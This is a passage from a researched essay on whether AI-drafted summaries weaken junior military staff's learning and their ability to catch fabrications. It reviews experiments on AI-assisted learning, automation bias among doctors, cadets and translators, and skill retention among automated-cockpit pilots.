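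Essay writing is even closer to staff drafting. The most commonly cited experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, examined writers' brain activity as well as their essays. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, cite it as evidence that AI help may reduce mental engagement and weaken later unaided work. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples, which makes its results uncertain. Lower brain activity during AI use would also be weak evidence of lost learning, since people naturally put less effort into a task while a tool is doing it for them. The study adds little to the evidence from the larger experiments.

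### Finding errors

One experiment separately tested the skill closest to review, which is finding faults in finished work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the experiment. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features, either by hand or with an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. They knew that a quiz would follow.

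The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand (d = 0.74). Anthropic describes this as 17% lower, the same number as in the Turkish exam, but here it means 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter lower in relative terms. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, and that difference was not statistically significant.

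The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find errors in code and explain them. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the task, including mistakes in how they used Trio, and had fixed them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they became better at debugging. Their explanation fits Wong's finding that students learned more from making and correcting their own errors than from correcting other people's. It would also mean that lieutenants learn to recognise bad drafts partly by writing clumsy ones themselves, which they no longer do when AI writes the first draft.

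The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people in the AI group had worked, and sorted them into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
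| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The bottom row is particularly relevant to staffs because those four people had the AI do the checking. They learned the least and took the longest. The top row is more hopeful. Like the people who had the AI write everything, those two let it write the code, but they then questioned it until they understood the result. A lieutenant could do the same with an AI draft by asking the AI to explain its claim that the battalion moved and to identify the report that supports it.

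The software blog Engineer's Codex objects that a group of two people is statistically meaningless, and that the quiz left out writing code, which is what AI helps with most. The first objection is sound and applies to every row of the table, especially because the programmers chose their own way of working. The second matters less here, since reviewers read and question work a machine has already written.

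Debugging is still only a rough proxy for catching fabrications. A programmer can often find a mistake by following the logic of the code or by running it. The sentence about the 41st Rocket Battalion is logical, and its only fault is that no report supports it. A debugging question also prompts people to look for an error, which an ordinary draft does not.

The debugging result also comes from one small experiment, and the wider evidence on programmers is less discouraging. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of coding studies in which AI raised productivity while people were using it but had no significant effect on what they learned. The debugging result is therefore a good reason to test reviewers directly, but a weak basis for predicting how many fabrications they will miss.

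### AI that teaches

In some experiments, people learned more with AI than without it. The most cited took place in a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared lessons from an AI tutor with classes in which students worked on problems together while an experienced instructor gave feedback. The 194 students covered surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, using the tutor for one topic and attending class for the other. They averaged 4.4 on a test after using the tutor and 3.6 after attending class, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Shimabukuro (2025), in a review written with AI help, puts the tutor's advantage at between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. Students also spent less time on the lesson when they used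 the tutor.

The effect is large and the class was a good one, so the result deserves to be taken seriously. But the test measured what students knew soon after a lesson. Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, describes it as a post-class quiz. Advocates of AI in military schools cite the experiment as evidence of lasting retention, which such a quiz can't establish. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who only reread a passage were ahead after five minutes but well behind a week later.

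The experiment also compared two kinds of teaching. Nobody worked through the physics alone, so we can't tell whether people learn more with the tutor than by working unaided, as a lieutenant does when writing a summary.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor encouraged students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer, KQED reports, and Kestin had given it the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Other experiments with AI that gives hints or feedback have had positive results too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, found that maths scores rose by 17% with hints written by ChatGPT and by less than 2% with no help. Hints from human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

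A little evidence also comes from professional training. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Experts rated AI-tutored trainees slightly higher than those taught by human experts, though this evidence is of low certainty, according to the review. In simulated surgery, trainees perform every step themselves, whether an AI or a human teaches them.

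These results are compatible with the losses in Turkey and in the fraction experiments. A tutor has the learner attempt a step and then comments on the attempt, while an answer-giving assistant does the step itself. The same language model can do either. Most AI drafting gives an officer an answer, since the text arrives finished. To use the model as a tutor, the officer would write the summary first and then ask the model which reports contradict it. None of these experiments tested this with staff writing, but the officer would still do the parts of the job that the tutoring experiments suggest are worth keeping.

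### Reducing the loss

The simplest remedy is a guardrail, a restriction built into the tool, such as an instruction to give hints instead of answers. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Tutor's guardrails removed most of the loss in the exam. The guardrails may not explain all of that improvement, because the researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions, according to KQED. It therefore probably made fewer mistakes than GPT Base and taught fewer of them.

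Guardrails are also easy to get around. Maier and colleagues point to research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and in which people bypassed the restrictions when an unrestricted tool was available. Military staff have ordinary chatbots on GenAI.mil, so at the end of a long shift they could use one of those to write a summary if a training version refused.

Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change how people use an unrestricted assistant. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took an unaided test of six. Some practised without AI. The others had an assistant that by default only explained how to approach a problem, but gave the full answer if asked. After each problem, some of these participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people judge their own thinking. This was a short note on how they had used the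 assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for in their own understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had done the work themselves, but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A further group got both the feedback and the points.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer, and raised scores on the unaided test by about five percentage points. It seems to have worked by weakening a habit. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without the feedback and 56% of the time with it. The improvement in test scores was only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating. People who had the feedback but no points scheme solved 67% of the test problems, about the same as people who had never had AI (65%). The feedback may therefore prevent a loss, but there is no sign that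 it makes practice with AI better than unaided practice.

The points scheme had no detectable effect on either outcome. People in the scheme used the assistant less overall, including for some explanations that might have helped them. A commander who discourages AI use might get the same result. To copy the feedback, the commander would tell a lieutenant at the end of the day, "You signed three summaries and opened 4 of the 90 reports behind them."

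In the same experiment, people who had the assistant without any intervention solved 62% of the test problems, not significantly fewer than the 65% solved by people without AI. This complicates the case against AI, although Maier and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect a d of 0.3 and could easily have missed a loss as small as the 0.2 that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment. Maier and colleagues also suggest that having to ask for a full answer may have been enough of an obstacle to keep this group working. Fewer than 40% of them ever asked for one, whereas most practice conversations with GPT Base in Turkey included at least one such request. If so, the default setting matters a great deal, and the worst default would be to fill in a whole summary before the lieutenant has opened a report.

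Another way to discourage people from using AI help is to make them spend more points on it. Wu and colleagues gave 124 adults logic puzzles in which they had to order six objects using a set of clues. In the middle of the session, some could spend a few points to have the AI place one object correctly, others had to spend more, and some had no AI. Afterwards, all the groups solved unaided puzzles equally accurately. But people who had needed only a few points for help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had AI and 87 seconds for people who had needed more points. An untimed test would not have shown this difference. It matters because reviewers usually have limited time, and one who takes a fifth longer over each query will check fewer claims before the briefing.

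Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. They modelled each person's improvement as follows:

- expected improvement = a + b × initial ability + c × share of time spent working alone

The estimate for c was positive but only just distinguishable from zero. Between two otherwise average people, an extra minute of independent work out of twenty was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of times someone asked for help made no difference to the prediction. Participants chose how long to wait, so more determined people may have both waited longer and improved more.

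Still, the result suggests that the order of work matters, and Wu and colleagues recommend tools that encourage a first attempt or delay their help, though they did not test this advice. The Harvard tutor took a similar approach, but it differed in so many other ways that its success can't be attributed to the order alone. The simplest version for a staff would be to have juniors write down their main judgement and the two reports that best support it before they open the AI draft.

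### Professionals over months and years

A three-month randomised trial with patent lawyers came closer to staff work. Under the plan in Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and senior lawyers would draft parts of a patent from an inventor's notes, then critique two sample drafts and mark corrections on them. They would do this twice, three months apart. Between the two rounds, the AI group would receive training and use a specialised tool in its daily work. Experts who didn't know which group a lawyer belonged to would grade the results.

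According to The Signal, a newsletter, 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part. With the tool, the quality of their work was 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days, and juniors gained the most. The lawyers then did a task without AI. Those who had been using it still outperformed the control group by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, but the advantage was among senior lawyers, who were 0.45 ahead. Juniors showed no average gain. Yao explains that more of them did well, and more did badly, than juniors who had never had the tool. The researchers took this to mean that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

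This is probably the most relevant result for staffs, because the participants were professionals, the work was writing, and the plan included correcting other people's drafts. The juniors lost nothing on average, which counts against the simple version of the claim that AI drafting reduces what novices learn. But every junior will eventually sign drafts, including those who did badly, so the average is not very reassuring. The junior lawyers had also presumably drafted some patents unaided before the trial began, which gave them more experience to start with than a lieutenant whose first summary is an AI draft.

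Another workplace result is encouraging. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied call-centre workers whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. Yao reports that during these outages the workers still handled chats faster than they had before they got the tool. They may have learned from the assistant, or they may just have gained experience over the months they used it. But answering customers quickly is a different skill from questioning a plausible sentence in a draft.

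Yao's own study covers the longest period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so measured a style of practice that AI would tend to produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick rounds of debugging. After ChatGPT came out, ordinary users who practised more in this style improved more slowly. Those one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

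The relationship was reversed among elite programmers at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which bans AI and supervises contestants in person. Among those who had started on Codeforces in the AI era, a bigger shift towards the AI-like style was associated with slightly higher team scores, though this result was of borderline significance. Yao's explanation is that the contest's qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to practise harder. A simpler possibility is that good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, whether or not they use AI.

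If Yao is right, armed forces could allow AI in daily work and still require juniors to pass a test without AI before they sign drafts. The test would show which juniors had not learned to review, but it wouldn't teach them, except perhaps by giving them a reason to practise.

### The probable cost for a junior officer

The experiments support the first claim, that AI drafting reduces what novices learn, mainly for people who take finished answers from the AI. These people tend to do worse when the AI is taken away. In tests straight after practice, the loss ranged from too small to detect, with an assistant that gave answers only on request, to about a quarter of the quiz score among the programmers. When people got hints or explanations, or had to make a first attempt themselves, they usually lost little or nothing and sometimes learned more. A junior who tidies up a complete AI draft is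 working in the way that tends to reduce learning, unless someone has arranged the job differently.

It is much harder to judge whether such losses add up over a career. A junior who skips the raw reports misses a little practice every day, and the habit of asking for one answer after another suggests that many will keep skipping them. Testing people immediately may also hide some of the loss, as it did for the students who only reread a passage. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed lasting losses.

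On the other hand, a student in an experiment can learn only from the task, while a lieutenant also hears briefings, argues with sergeants and has to answer the commander's questions. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the effects of AI did not differ significantly between longer and shorter periods of use. This is only weak evidence that the harm to learning stops growing, because university courses are far shorter than the time it takes to become head of an intelligence section.

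The AI in the fraction and puzzle experiments was also set up to be right, so participants lost practice but did not learn false things from it. AI drafts contain fabrications, and a junior who relies on them risks learning false things (mis-skilling) as well as never learning the skill (never-skilling). The losses in those experiments therefore don't include harms such as a lieutenant remembering a fabricated claim that the rocket battalion once moved to Kell Farm.

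## Experiments on whether knowledge helps people catch a machine's errors

Lieutenants who work from AI drafts may end up knowing less about the enemy, but this harms their reviewing only if they need the missing knowledge to catch fabrications. Researchers can test this directly by showing the same wrong output to people who know more and people who know less, and seeing who accepts it. They have done this mainly with doctors, and also with tutors, army cadets and translators.

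These experiments test for automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call errors of commission and errors of omission (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). A reviewer who approves the draft's invented claim that the rocket battalion moved to Kell Farm makes an error of commission, by acting on something false. Failing to notice that the draft left out the most important report of the night is an error of omission. Most of the experiments test only for errors of commission.

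A novice who agrees with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't always show automation bias. The most informative experiments therefore also measure how well people perform without the machine.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment is from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact simulated the product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

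| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, making only about a third fewer mistakes than the inexperienced radiologists.

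When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost indistinguishable. An intelligence section head who compared a lieutenant and a major on a week of sound AI drafts might likewise conclude that they were equally good reviewers.

Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to real clinics, because the simulated product was wrong far more often than tools in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers. A real tool's rarer errors might be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

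The problem also arises with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A captain's confident but mistaken draft might have misled a major in much the same way.

Dratsch's figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the beginners would have misread on their own. In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery) that weren't there. For the falsely marked scans, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks but only 7 with them. Moderately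 experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

With only three readers at each level, this result could partly reflect a few individuals. If it holds up, it is a problem for screening reviewers with an unaided test. On these scans, such a test would have shown no difference between the groups, although one group went on to believe most of what the machine marked. A test for reviewers should probably include some drafts that are wrong.

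### Trainees and misleading risk estimates

Staff review text rather than scans. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) came closer to staff work because its 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) read written descriptions of breast images instead of viewing the images. ChatGPT wrote the 15 fictitious cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Both were right in one version of the case and wrong in the other, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

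Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents had to choose the next step, such as a biopsy or more imaging.

| Residents | Chose the right next step, AI right | Chose the right next step, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

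The junior residents did worst in cases of cancer, where accuracy mattered most. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. The senior residents' accuracy did not fall.

A few years of training protected these residents almost completely, whereas the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were badly misled. Differences between the two tasks could explain this. Atman and colleagues' wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the written case spelled out the findings that contradicted them. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge ambiguous images after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row. Knowledge probably protects best when an error is large and the evidence against it is stated explicitly. If so, a major would be quite likely to notice that a draft wrongly puts rocket launchers 3 kilometres from the river,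 but less likely to notice that it names the wrong battalion among several that could plausibly have moved.

Some of the gap between the two groups of residents has little to do with trust in AI. Even with correct estimates, the juniors put only 57.3% of cases in the right BI-RADS group, compared with 88% for the seniors. The experiment was also small, and the residents answered an online form without supervision.

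Atman and colleagues found another weakness that more knowledge alone may not fix. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents still classified the case correctly, they followed its mistaken advice about what to do next 19.4% of the time. A staff reviewer would make the equivalent mistake by doubting that the battalion moved but leaving in the forecast of an attack that depends on the move.

Errors of omission are harder to study, but one experiment that Sánchez reviews suggests that professional knowledge does little to help people catch them. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their knowledge was the same both times, but their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study didn't compare levels of experience, and it deliberately included an unusual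 number of AI errors. Still, the result is a reason for caution with summaries, because a summary leaves out most of what the reports contain and doesn't show the reviewer what is missing.

### When experts reject good advice

Experts could appear to resist a machine's errors only because they resist advice in general. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even advice better than their own judgement, while novices followed poor advice without enough scrutiny. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis.

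*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices recruited online as they made tutoring decisions with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The novices followed the AI more. They made more mistakes when it was wrong, but they were more accurate overall because it was usually right. The experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. When the AI gave its reasoning in writing, people accepted more of its suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so an AI draft with a fluent explanation may be harder to review.

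In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists examining patients' gullets for early signs of cancer made similar mistakes. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. Non-experts more often used correct suggestions to fix their own mistakes.

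In radiology, knowledge seems to help people tell good advice from bad. If expertise only made people stubborn, they would catch more false claims but also query more sound ones, as with a lower threshold in signal detection theory. In the mammography results, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much better than the beginners when the suggestions were wrong and slightly better when they were right. The same was true of Atman and colleagues' senior residents, who also adjusted their trust. They gave wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5 and right ones a 5, while the juniors gave 3 and 4. The tutors' results fit the stubbornness explanation better, perhaps because what counts as good tutoring is more a matter of opinion than whether a tumour is present.

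### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

Armed forces could respond by teaching people about AI, which is quicker than teaching them about the enemy. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured both kinds of knowledge in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used a few visible features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

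Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about how much they had heard about AI and used it. People with the least background switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a brief introduction to AI could make staff trust it more. The lower rate among people with the most background is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly and so very few were real experts.

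Skill at the task also affected how often people switched after AI advice. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. The skilled participants switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to people who had done badly in practice.

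But these figures measure how often people took advice, right or wrong, not how often they caught errors. Participants also learned from the feedback how well they were doing, so the skilled ones may have switched less because they felt confident. Few participants were very skilled. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how novices take advice than of how expertise affects people's use of it.

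Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time looked separately at wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. The cadets were no more likely than the public to reject correct advice.

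This is good news about young officers, but it is hard to attribute to knowledge. The cadets knew more about AI and had scored 77% in the practice rounds, against the public's 52%. Yet neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether people were cadets or members of the public, so something else must explain most of the difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest West Point's training in decision-making and responsible AI use, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Other possible explanations are that the academy selects its students and that the public took the survey three years earlier, in 2022. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military.

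The cadets also had everything they needed in the picture and a guide to the features, so they didn't have to know how an enemy unit usually behaves. The result is most relevant to fabrications that a reviewer can expose by opening the cited report, and it suggests that good habits may matter more than expertise in catching them.

Teaching professionals about AI has not made them immune to its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 registered physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About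 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given the sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. The flawed advice misled physicians despite their medical knowledge, even though they had been taught that language models make mistakes and were free to ignore the recommendations. However, the trial didn't compare physicians by experience. It also had no group without the course, so, as Sánchez points out, it doesn't show that the course was useless, since the physicians might have done worse without it.

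### Translators who correct machine drafts

Translators have for years done work much like reviewing AI drafts. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine's translation using the original text. As with an intelligence summary, the draft may read well and still misstate its source, but the reviewer can check it against that source.

Students often fail to check a machine's draft against its source. In *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of gender bias in machine translation, students and professionals corrected machine translations from English into Italian. The students made fewer edits and spent less time than the professionals, who fixed a poor translation of "overseeing" that the students missed. The students mostly read the Italian and corrected the gender of words there, probably because their English was weaker. A lieutenant who finds raw reports hard to interpret may similarly rely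 on the draft because it is easier to read.

In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 Spanish-speaking students corrected ChatGPT's translation of a short German news story about inflation. They tended to trust smooth sentences that subtly distorted the original, and they also rewrote sentences that were already acceptable. Of the 132 errors and changes recorded, 28% were unnecessary but harmless changes and 21% were errors that the students had introduced themselves. Specialist terms caused the most trouble, at 34% of the total. One would expect this mix of too much trust and too much suspicion from reviewers who can't tell sound claims from false ones. However, eight of the 20 students handed in translations without any errors.

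Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, directly compared 30 professional translators employed by the EU with 30 students, tracking their eye movements and keystrokes as they corrected the same machine errors. Translation competence affected how they recognised and corrected errors. This supports the view that experts review differently, though it doesn't establish how many more errors they catch.

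Better machine translations can be harder for students to correct. In 2014 Masaru Yamada had 43 Japanese university students correct an English-to-Japanese translation by Google Translate. Google later switched to a neural network, the technology from which language models developed, and Yamada repeated the experiment with 28 similar students and the same text. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) reports the results.

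| | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine's draft | 31 | 10 |
| Share of them that students corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The final translations improved because the new system made far fewer major errors. But the students caught a smaller share of those errors, although they reported about as much effort as before. Yamada suggests that the neural system's errors were harder to correct because they looked more like a human's. The errors may also have been easier to miss because they were rare, as unusual items are for baggage screeners. Yamada cites a professional standard of 85% for comparison, but it comes from a study of English and Italian, so it is only a rough benchmark.

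Yamada's students had spent two or three of their 15 weekly classes on post-editing but still missed about a third of the major errors. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the classes may have helped somewhat. Mihalache and Varela Salinas cite a 1987 estimate that translators become comfortable with post-editing after about 100,000 words. At 400 words a page, that is 250 one-page summaries, or most of a year for a lieutenant who reviews one a day. The lieutenant could also become comfortable without becoming accurate, especially without feedback on missed errors.

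### Whether drafting gives better protection than reading

None of these experiments separates knowledge gained by drafting from knowledge gained by reading. The very experienced radiologists had written reports for years, but they had also read other people's reports and seen many more images. Atman and colleagues' senior residents had more years of training as well as a hands-on rotation, so the comparison can't isolate the rotation's effect. Professional translators have usually both translated and read a great deal.

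Yamada's 2014 experiment comes closest to testing this. It compared students' grades for translating from scratch with their ability to correct machine translations. All the students with poor grades were poor post-editors, but only some of those with good grades were good ones. This suggests that reviewers need to be able to produce the work themselves, but that this ability isn't enough. Yamada concluded that correcting a neural system's output takes almost the same competence as translating from scratch, and that students therefore need training in translation. But good grades also reflect good English and hard work, either of which would help a student correct the machine even without translation experience. The result shows that people who can't draft tend to review badly, but it doesn't show that the others learned to review by drafting.

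The programmers who did worse at debugging after learning with AI are further evidence about drafting, though from a different kind of work. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives another reason to doubt how well people learn from AI output. In its experiments, an AI wrongly divided fictitious patients into those who were very sensitive to a treatment and those who weren't. Practising physicians treated the patients and saw the results, but struggled to learn from them that both groups responded equally. If an AI's label can obscure evidence that doctors see for themselves, a lieutenant who reads each day's reports through an AI draft may learn less than one who reads the reports directly.

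How well knowledge protects a reviewer depends heavily on the error. In the two mammography experiments, when the AI was wrong, the more experienced group made between a third and four-fifths fewer mistakes than the least experienced. Those tasks required interpretation, and a beginner could not have worked out what a shadow on an image meant just by being careful. The tasks resemble the version of the rocket battalion example in which drone report 22 shows six unidentified trucks. For fabrications of that kind, the second claim is well supported.

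It is much weaker for the original version, because even a beginner can catch that error by opening the report, while an expert who trusts the draft might not open it and so miss the error.

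## Studies of pilots who fly with automation

The experiments with doctors and translators compared people who knew more with people who knew less, mostly on a single day, so they can't show what happens to experts who supervise a machine for years, as airline pilots do. An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, its flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a planned route, and other systems check for faults. The pilots set all this up, monitor it and take over when it fails. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

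Bainbridge argued that people who supervise automation lose the knowledge they need to take over from it. Simulator studies suggest that this happens to pilots who fly with automation, but that the thinking flying requires declines much more than their handling of the controls.

### Turning off the automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. The pilots spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying around Memphis, an airport most had never used. A copilot working for the researchers followed the pilots' instructions but never pointed out a problem.

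To test hand flying, the researchers had the pilots fly with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the autopilot and flight director, but the group still flew well that way. While arriving at the airport, pilots using only the basic instruments strayed more than 10 knots from 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, pilots flying by hand missed 38% of assigned speeds with the flight director and 6% without it.

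The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All of the pilots had trained thoroughly in this method but no longer practised it.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
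| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a navigation error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, as the top two rows show. They went wrong when they failed to look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but didn't descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to do "flat-out intellectual work" to build a picture of the flight in their heads and keep it updated.

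The study can't establish that automation caused these errors. It had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand, and nobody had tested the 16 pilots earlier in their careers. Navigating by beacon around a strange airport may also be harder than holding a speed. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of position got significantly worse.

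### Noticing a fault and checking it

The researchers also gave the pilots three faulty instruments and secretly switched off the system that would have warned them of the faults. With one exception, every pilot remarked on every fault.

The pilots' responses then varied much more. When one altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, the other altimeters in the cockpit were still correct, but five of the 16 pilots didn't appear to look at them. All five strayed from their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator was wrong, six pilots didn't check the alternatives, and seven never diagnosed the fault. In the last case, every airspeed reading was false. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

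A reviewer would make the equivalent of the altimeter error by saying that the rocket battalion's move to Kell Farm seemed odd and then approving the summary without opening drone report 22. Teaching staff what should look suspicious would not prevent that. Reviewers may also notice less than the pilots did, because a fabricated sentence looks like the sentences around it, while a false altimeter reading visibly disagrees with the other instruments.

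Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots did. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

### Where pilots' thoughts go

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves.

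Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect relationship, so mind-wandering could account for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Mind-wandering correlated more strongly with the number of stall warnings, at 0.76, but had no significant relationship with errors in hand flying.

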